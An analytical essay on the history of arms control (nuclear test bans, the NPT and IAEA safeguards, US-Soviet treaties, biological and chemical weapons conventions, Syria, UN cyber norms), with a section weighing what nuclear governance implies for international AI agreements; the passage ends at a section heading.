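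The UN contributed to the pressure for a test ban treaty, but not to its terms. The General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on testing, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records, and American leaders cared about opinion abroad. In 1954 President Eisenhower had complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would isolate China, which was close to building a bomb, and he told his envoy to explore joint action with Moscow against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

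France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980. Neither faced a penalty under the treaty, since they had not joined it, so their decisions to stop are fairly good evidence for Finnemore and Sikkink's claim that a spreading norm can change the conduct of states that have the capability and refuse to join. But the change took more than a decade, and both countries could still test underground.

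### An identical draft from two rivals

Most states had no nuclear weapons, and the superpowers wanted to prevent them from acquiring any. In 1961, on Ireland's initiative, the General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Negotiations took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which reported to the UN and which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly.

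The two chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union, first had to settle their dispute about West Germany. The Americans had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, to satisfy the West Germans without giving them a bomb. The Soviets thought the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Once the Americans let the proposal lapse in 1966, the two governments could agree privately on the treaty's core. States with nuclear weapons would not transfer them to anyone or help others make them, and all other parties would not acquire them.

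On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the treaty. Article III, on inspection, was blank. Western European countries already had a joint nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and the superpowers had not yet agreed whether it could replace international inspectors.

The other delegations spent the next ten months trying to change the text, first in Geneva and then at the General Assembly in New York. They won several additions but left its core unchanged.

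| Subject | Superpowers' draft, August 1967 | Final treaty, June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | A statement of intent in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament (Article VI) |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to use it and to take part in exchanging information | Also covers equipment and materials, with a duty on states able to help to do so (Article IV) |
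| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the parties decide on an extension |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority of parties want them |
| Inspection | Blank | International safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons, which may make their agreements individually or as a group (Article III) |

These states had leverage because a non-proliferation treaty would be worthless if the countries most able to build a bomb refused to sign. West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and India could all have built one in time. Italy was among those that objected to giving up nuclear weapons permanently without knowing how the nuclear powers would behave. Industrial countries also worried that inspections would expose their commercial secrets, and in December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to accept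 inspections of their civilian nuclear plants.

The states without nuclear weapons got much less on disarmament than they wanted. India and others had asked the nuclear powers to stop building nuclear weapons as part of the same bargain. Article VI requires negotiations but doesn't mention any particular weapon, number or date. States without allies also wanted protection from nuclear attack. In a separate resolution, the Security Council recognised that it would have to act immediately after such an attack, but any nuclear-armed permanent member could veto that action.

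On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India and France. The vote showed that states well beyond the two alliances accepted the text. The treaty took effect in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the five that qualify are the Security Council's permanent members. France and China did not join until 1992.

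The 25-year limit gave the other parties a second chance to bargain. In 1995 they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely, alongside a promise to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996. India then blocked the test ban treaty in Geneva under the consensus rule, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still isn't in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Even so, for many years only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. American officials now accuse China of having resumed testing, and the two governments have met quietly this year to discuss the charge, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

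### Whether the treaty stopped anyone

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The NPT is not the only reason, because many of its members never wanted a bomb and gave up little by joining. India, Israel and Pakistan did want one and never joined. Downs and colleagues would expect high compliance with a treaty when many members give up little and states that want what it bans can stay out.

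South Korea is a better test. In the early 1970s it had a secret weapons programme and was buying a French plant to extract plutonium. The United States warned Seoul that their alliance was at risk, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the purchase. American pressure probably mattered more than the treaty, which fits Verdier's account of common rules backed by bilateral threats and guarantees. But the treaty gave Washington a clear standard to hold South Korea to, and gave South Korea's neighbours a way to check compliance afterwards. South Africa went further than any other country when it dismantled six finished bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors examine its records. Its government mainly wanted to end the country's isolation, and the treaty gave it a recognised way to show that the weapons were gone.

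The NPT did not restrain the superpowers in the same way. Despite Article VI, their stockpiles grew from nearly 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. This is what Verdier's theory predicts.

### How inspectors check, and where they failed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an independent organisation that reports to the UN. Under the NPT, each party without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and keeps accounts of every transfer. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. This system, known as safeguards, is supposed to make secret diversion risky by raising the alarm in time, but it doesn't physically prevent a government from making a bomb.

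The IAEA bases its detection targets on how much material a first bomb might need and how quickly a state could use it. It defines this amount, a "significant quantity", as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month for material that could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing. Faster detection does not guarantee a faster response, because the IAEA's board can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish it.

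Iraq exploited the difference between declared and undeclared sites. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors who regularly visited its main research centre confirmed that the declared material was there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings, some at the same centre. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to take environmental samples. About 140 states have brought it into force, but a government planning to cheat can still decline to join.

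Inspectors found signs that North Korea had understated its plutonium production, but governments failed to solve the problem. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Chemical analysis soon showed that it had probably separated more, and on more occasions. When the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

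A bilateral deal then froze North Korea's plutonium programme, which the UN system had been unable to do. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States promised fuel oil and help in obtaining new reactors in exchange for the freeze, which IAEA inspectors monitored. The deal held for eight years but collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has since imposed many rounds of sanctions without reversing the programme, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

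### The limits the superpowers placed on themselves

Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own arsenals without the UN. On the day the NPT opened for signature, they announced that they would hold talks on missiles. The timing suggests that other states' demands for disarmament had some influence, though both governments also had military and financial reasons to talk.

| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked | How it ended |
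|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Froze missile launchers on land at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet; capped those on submarines at 710 and 950 | Satellites and other national means | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites and other national means | US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001 | US withdrawal in 2019 |
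| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 on-site inspections a year, plus data exchanges | Expired in February 2026 |

The early agreements closely fit Coe and Vaynman's prediction. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit that number. Both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile.

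The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with the prediction. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, 1,846 of them Soviet, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other's country. Both governments were abolishing the weapons concerned, so inspectors learned little that would help in a war. But New START opened to inspection forces that both still depended on. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. After nearly forty years of practice, the two states had found a way to check a limit without revealing much else.

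Arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow did more than any UN treaty to limit the largest arsenals, but they lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. American officials say that in the late 2000s Russia began testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the violation. If the American account is right, the withdrawal came about a decade after the tests began. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

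Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no agreement followed. When the treaty expired, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in decades.

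### After New START: the Shenzhen meeting

President Trump has said he wants a new treaty that includes China. China has less reason to accept a limit because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A freeze at current numbers would keep China far behind, although an equal ceiling would allow China to build more warheads.

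On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their joint statement is a political commitment that contains no limits on arsenals and no steps towards such limits.

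China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks, a possible sign of movement. But Trump said the same morning that when the Chinese are asked to stop building weapons, they ask whether he would give up 2,000 of his own, and that this would be hard for him. If that is accurate, China still holds to the condition in substance. China also broke off its last nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, over American arms transfers to Taiwan.

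Other countries had reason to worry about the format. Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) reported fears that the three leaders might try to divide the world into spheres of influence. The leaders' statement endorsed UN reform without specifying any changes, and criticised the International Criminal Court. The nuclear dialogue excludes the other 190 UN members, although two of the participants have arsenals that could destroy most of those countries.

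### A ban without the nuclear powers

Many of those members had already lost patience with Article VI. In 2017 the General Assembly convened a conference that could adopt a treaty by vote, so the nuclear powers could not block it. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The treaty, which took effect in January 2021, bans its parties from having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

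Supporters of the 2017 treaty never expected the nuclear powers to sign it quickly. They hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier campaigns did with landmines, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has cut its arsenal because of the treaty, and China's has grown considerably since 2017. It may be too early to judge, since France took eleven years to follow the 1963 norm against open-air tests. But France could keep its weapons programme by testing underground, whereas a nuclear power that complied with the 2017 treaty would have to give up its weapons.

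### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including many that discuss an IAEA for AI. Hatz finds that they often use this history for purposes other than copying an institution, such as learning from past failures or making ambitious proposals seem thinkable.

The Baruch Plan is the clearest warning for AI agreements. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China might see a freeze on the size of AI training runs as unfair if American companies kept their larger stock of chips. It might also see an agreement as unfair if it opened Chinese data centres to inspection before American developers accepted any limit. The Soviet Union faced both problems in 1946, and the plan's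 well-designed UN agency did not solve them.

The objections concern the technology more than the diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, that AI already has wide economic uses, and that its dangers are less obvious than those of bombs that had just destroyed two cities. They also note that additional nuclear weapons don't add much strategic value once a country can survive a first strike and retaliate. AI has no obvious point at which further improvements stop being valuable. This difference is especially relevant to the bilateral treaties, since the superpowers could accept ceilings on missiles when more missiles would hardly have made them safer. A government that expects every improvement in AI to bring a further advantage has much less reason to accept a ceiling.

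Nuclear safeguards are also difficult to apply to AI. Several of the papers Hatz reviews compare advanced chips to uranium, because both are physical and few suppliers can produce them. In one of them, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if it focused on chips and if governments prepared the methods in advance. But chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Plutonium accounting also relies on theft leaving a shortfall, whereas a model's trained parameters can be copied out of a data centre with the original still in place.

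Hatz replies to such objections that a mismatch is useful because it tells policymakers which nuclear methods to avoid. That is a good defence of studying the history, but it gives less support to any particular proposal. A comparison can be informative even when it doesn't fit, so its being informative doesn't show that the proposal would work.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. States without the bomb could then demand something in return, because the treaty depended on their signatures. In AI, the United States and China would need the cooperation of the few places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and of countries that host large data centres. Most other governments would have much less to withhold than West Germany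 or India had in 1968.

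## Biological and chemical weapons: two-power drafts that became treaties for all

The United States and the Soviet Union privately settled the draft that grew into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They used the same method for biological weapons in 1971 and a looser version of it for chemical weapons in 1990. Both efforts led to treaties that are open to every state and ban the weapons for everyone, including the great powers. But only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, and the two treaties' records are very different.

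### The biological ban of 1972

Diplomats had long treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In 1969 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and the United States supported it. The Soviet Union objected that splitting the two might speed up the chemical arms race. That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971, and on 5 August it and the United States submitted separate but identical drafts, according to the U.S. State Department's history of the treaty. The General Assembly commended the final text by 110 votes to none, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975.

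The convention bans the production and stockpiling of biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Legality therefore depends largely on intention, so an anthrax culture that is lawful in a vaccine project would be unlawful in a weapons project. A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Britain's original draft gave the UN Secretary-General a role in investigating alleged use, but the superpowers left that out. Each could veto an investigation of itself, so neither had accepted any real check on its own conduct. France abstained in the Assembly partly because it thought the controls were inadequate.

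The United States gave up very little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because it had already destroyed its stocks on Nixon's orders. His government saw little use for germ weapons when the country had nuclear ones. This fits Mearsheimer's view that great powers accept only the limits they have already chosen.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme as the treaty was coming into force. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

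In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some Western scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme that year. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

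Fourteen years passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. In the repeated game, with a payoff of 5 for cheating alone, retaliation delayed that long would deter only a government with a δ of at least 0.95 a year. The game also assumes that the victim retaliates, but Britain and the United States instead raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms they did not want to endanger.

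A smaller group was no better at checking compliance. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories on terms the others accepted. American officials say Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Nobody took the Soviet case to the Security Council. In 2022, Russia became the first government to lodge a formal complaint there under the convention, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an inquiry.

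### The protocol of 2001 and the working group of 2026

In 1994 the parties set up a group to draft binding measures to strengthen the convention. The group's protocol would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, sent inspectors to a random selection of them, and let any party request an investigation of a suspicious site. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets. Other governments also objected, some over export controls, but under the consensus rule the American objection was enough to block the protocol.

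Iraq's history gives some support to each side of this dispute. UN inspectors had broad rights of access there after 1991, but still needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. They obtained the admission partly by asking why Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. The Americans were probably right that a determined state could hide a programme from occasional inspections. But the Soviet programme was so large that a duty to declare sites and account for supplies would have made it much harder to hide.

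The parties did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022, when they created a working group that also decides by consensus. Most delegations support its draft report, but Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because no state is bound by any paragraph if the whole report fails. The report would set up one mechanism to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation. On verification, delegates have mostly been negotiating a list of what later discussions might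 cover, so even adopting the whole report would not create an inspectorate.

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, leaving the group five working days to finish its work. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI was making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, and that the convention had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). A separate ban on using AI to make such weapons would face the same verification problem.

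CBW Events still credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. The Soviet Union tried to hide its programme, which suggests that the norm had some force, although secrecy also protected Moscow from an American response. Many states may simply have found germs too unpredictable to be useful in war.

### The chemical deal of 1990

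The United States and the Soviet Union had by far the largest known chemical arsenals. In September 1989, a conference in Geneva was already negotiating a global ban. That month the two countries agreed to exchange data on their stocks and visit some of each other's storage sites and weapons plants, and two civilian chemical plants on each side. On 1 June 1990 they signed a destruction agreement. Each would stop production, start destroying its weapons by the end of 1992 and have no more than 5,000 tons left ten years later. Inspectors would be present continuously at the destruction plants. The White House (1990) described the deal as a way to give the global ban new impetus.

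The two governments also tried to protect their own position. Under the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official text of the agreement (1990), each would cut its stock to 500 tons within eight years of a global treaty entering into force. A special conference would then decide whether enough states had joined to justify destroying the rest. Approval would require the votes of all attending states that had publicly declared chemical weapons by the end of 1991 and had joined promptly, so each superpower could in effect have vetoed the destruction of its own remaining stock.

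Other countries disliked a plan that let two states keep chemical weapons that everyone else had to give up. In May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, President Bush dropped the condition and accepted complete destruction. The war and Bush's interest in the treaty may have mattered as much as the objections, but in the wider negotiation the superpowers accepted stricter terms than they had asked of each other. The bilateral agreement never took effect, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Geneva conference finished in 1992, came into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties.

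The two great powers had placed equal limits on themselves, which fits poorly with the prediction drawn from Verdier. Accepting those limits was easier because chemical weapons had lost most of their military value for countries with nuclear arsenals.

### How chemical inspections work

The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and independent of the UN. Each new member declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and its plans for destroying both. It also declares civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules. The first covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. The second covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and the third covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

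Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. On a routine visit, the host must get the team to the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country, according to the American Chemical Society. Staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the plant, its safety rules and confidential areas before the inspection begins. Inspectors have unimpeded access to weapons facilities. At civilian plants they mainly check equipment and records, and they can take samples. Outside laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW must pass regular proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

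Routine visits cover only declared sites, the weakness Iraq had exploited in nuclear safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* therefore lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The timetable below draws on that article and the treaty's verification annex, which FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces.

| Deadline | Step |
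|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council may stop the inspection, but only with 31 votes |
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives | The OPCW's director-general tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | The state brings the team to the edge of the site |
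| Within 108 hours of arrival | The state lets the team inside |

The voting rule is the reverse of the Security Council veto. A suspected state cannot vote on its own case and would need three-quarters of the Executive Council to vote to protect it.

Once inspectors are inside, the host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to listed substances and their breakdown products. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle doubts about its compliance in another way. The treaty calls this managed access, and it addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much. Nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute. No party has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).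 By then 51 parties had not told the organisation where a team should enter their country. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one has to share some of its intelligence, and if the team finds nothing, the accused government gains a political victory.

The OPCW's work on declared weapons has been much more successful. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it since 1997, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished in 2017. The United States had almost 28,000 and destroyed its last rocket in July 2023. Both missed their final deadline of 2012 by years and faced no penalty. Still, the bilateral deal would have let them keep 10,000 tons between them.

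The total does not cover weapons that a state never declared. In 2018 attackers used the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy in England. Britain, which blames Russia, sanctioned seven Russian scientists in July 2026 over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)).

### Why industry accepted one inspectorate and opposed the other

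Chemical companies helped design the inspections they would face. They advised negotiators, hosted trial visits and pressed for rules to protect trade secrets. American producers then lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. They stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

American drug companies opposed the visits in the biological protocol because one sample might reveal a valuable bacterial strain or production method to an inspector, and the protocol offered them no comparable commercial benefit. Biological inspections would have been harder even with industry's support, because a small laboratory can quickly grow a dangerous quantity of an agent and destroy the evidence just as fast.

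AI companies share the drug companies' worry about secrets. But training a frontier model takes a very large building full of specialised chips, and such a building is easier to find than a biological laboratory.

### Syria: a deal in Geneva, inspectors from The Hague

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama threatened to strike the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad, and Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. On 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, agreed in Geneva on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

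OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gave Syria a week to list its weapons and required it to let inspectors into "any and all sites". The OPCW was to finish its first inspections by November, and all chemical weapons material was to be gone by mid-2014. Washington and Moscow had also agreed on an estimate of the stockpile's size, which inspectors could compare with Syria's own figures.

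The framework was only a political commitment. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted the destruction plan, and hours later the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2118, which made the plan binding on Syria. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russia deal* (2013), Kerry had said that any violation would lead to Security Council measures, while Lavrov had said that cases must first go through the OPCW and that the measures would not include force. The resolution provided for measures after a violation, but the Council would have to vote on them, and Russia could veto them.

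Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and a joint OPCW–UN mission supervised their removal during the civil war. Syria was supposed to ship them out by 5 February 2014, but the last shipment left on 23 June, too late to finish destroying them by the mid-2014 deadline. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest. Assad would hardly have given up this arsenal without the threat of strikes and pressure from Moscow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) judged that he had "little choice but to cooperate". It also expected the Security Council to back military action if he cheated, which proved far too optimistic.

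Assad did cheat. His government kept changing its declaration, and OPCW staff never accepted it as complete. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, on rebel-held towns. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint OPCW–UN investigation to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. It blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Russia then vetoed attempts to extend the investigation, which ended that November. After chemicals killed dozens of people in Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have asked for a challenge inspection first. An inspection would have had a better legal basis than the bombing,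 but Assad had already shown that he could cooperate with inspectors while hiding weapons.

The OPCW could carry on because no member has a veto there. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, despite Russian opposition, to let its staff identify attackers. Two years later the investigators found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. This was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Trapp (2019), who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that it had handled compliance problems well until the Syrian attacks polarised its members.

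Washington and Moscow put pressure on Assad, but they could not easily have provided the inspectors or the legal authority themselves. Syria was unlikely to admit American inspectors, and few other governments would have trusted Russian ones. The OPCW had trained staff, tested procedures and 16 years of experience, and the Security Council could make the plan legally binding. The two powers' agreement on Syria broke down within a few years, and any prospect of UN enforcement ended with it, but the OPCW inspectorate remained.

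Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. By September 2026 they had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency. Assad had hidden some of these weapons for more than ten years, and the inspectors reached them only after his government fell.

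## Cyber operations: UN norms and the Obama–Xi agreement of 2015

Governments have also tried to limit cyber operations, meaning the use of computer networks to spy, steal or cause damage. Cyber operations resemble AI more than nuclear or chemical weapons do, because the United States and China are both leading powers, private companies own most of the networks, and the weapons are software that anyone can copy.

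In June 2015, American and Chinese experts at the UN agreed on voluntary norms, and in September the two countries' presidents made a separate deal. The norms mainly covered attacks that cause damage, while the deal covered the theft of business secrets. Comparing them therefore can't show whether UN or bilateral negotiation works better on a single problem, but it shows what the same two governments agreed to through each in the same year.

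### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a draft resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote, according to a UN fact sheet, *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019). The resolution (United Nations, 1998) asked governments for their views on matters such as whether to develop international principles in this area. Russia wanted a treaty, and its delegation was still pressing for binding agreements in July 2026, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The United States has preferred to apply existing international law and add voluntary norms.

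The UN General Assembly gave the work on cyber norms to small groups of government experts, and later to bodies open to every member state. All of them worked by consensus.

| Years | Body | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Expert group | 15 | No report |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | 15 | Report on threats and possible cooperation |
| 2012–13 | Expert group | 15 | Agreement that international law applies in cyberspace |
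| 2014–15 | Expert group | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | 25 | No report |
| 2019–21 | Expert group | 25 | Detailed guidance on the eleven norms |
| 2019–21 | Open-ended working group | All | Endorsement of the norms by the wider membership |
| 2021–25 | Open-ended working group | All | Directory of national contact points; plan for a permanent body |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All | First sessions in March and July 2026 |

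The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists eleven norms. Three describe what states should not do. A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. It should not damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It should not harm another country's emergency response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, or use its own teams to attack others. The other eight encourage good practice, such as answering requests for help, weighing the evidence before blaming anyone, respecting human rights online and reporting software flaws.

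The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* notes that the United States got the norms it most wanted, on infrastructure and response teams. None of the eleven norms mentions espionage or the theft of trade secrets, Washington's main complaint against China at the time.

The norms also required little that states had not already accepted. The experts wrote that norms do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law". The infrastructure norm covers only acts contrary to a state's existing legal obligations, so its meaning depends on how international law applies to hacking, which governments disagreed about.

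### What happened to the norms in practice

Later in 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report, but it did not assign anyone to check whether they were. In 2020 Argentina, Australia, Kenya and others proposed that governments voluntarily survey their own implementation, in a *Joint Proposal* published by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT). Such a survey can show which countries have set up an emergency response team, but no government is likely to list its own attacks.

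The public record of attacks is discouraging. In December 2015, six months after the experts finished, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Russia, which had an expert in the group that wrote the norms, denies involvement. Segal's *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock* also cites the 2017 WannaCry attack, which reached 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Investigators suspected North Korea of that attack.

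China's conduct is harder to judge against the norms. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, the hackers may not have broken the infrastructure norm, because it covers activity that damages or impairs a system and they had only gained access.

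The norms have been more useful as a standard for accusations than as a restraint on attacks. When the United States blamed Iran for a destructive attack on Albania's government in 2022, it cited the norm on critical infrastructure and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Citing the norm gives other governments a reason to regard the response as fair. The case is much weaker evidence that the norms have led any government to call off an attack, although such a decision would probably stay secret.

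### The failure of 2017 and the permanent mechanism

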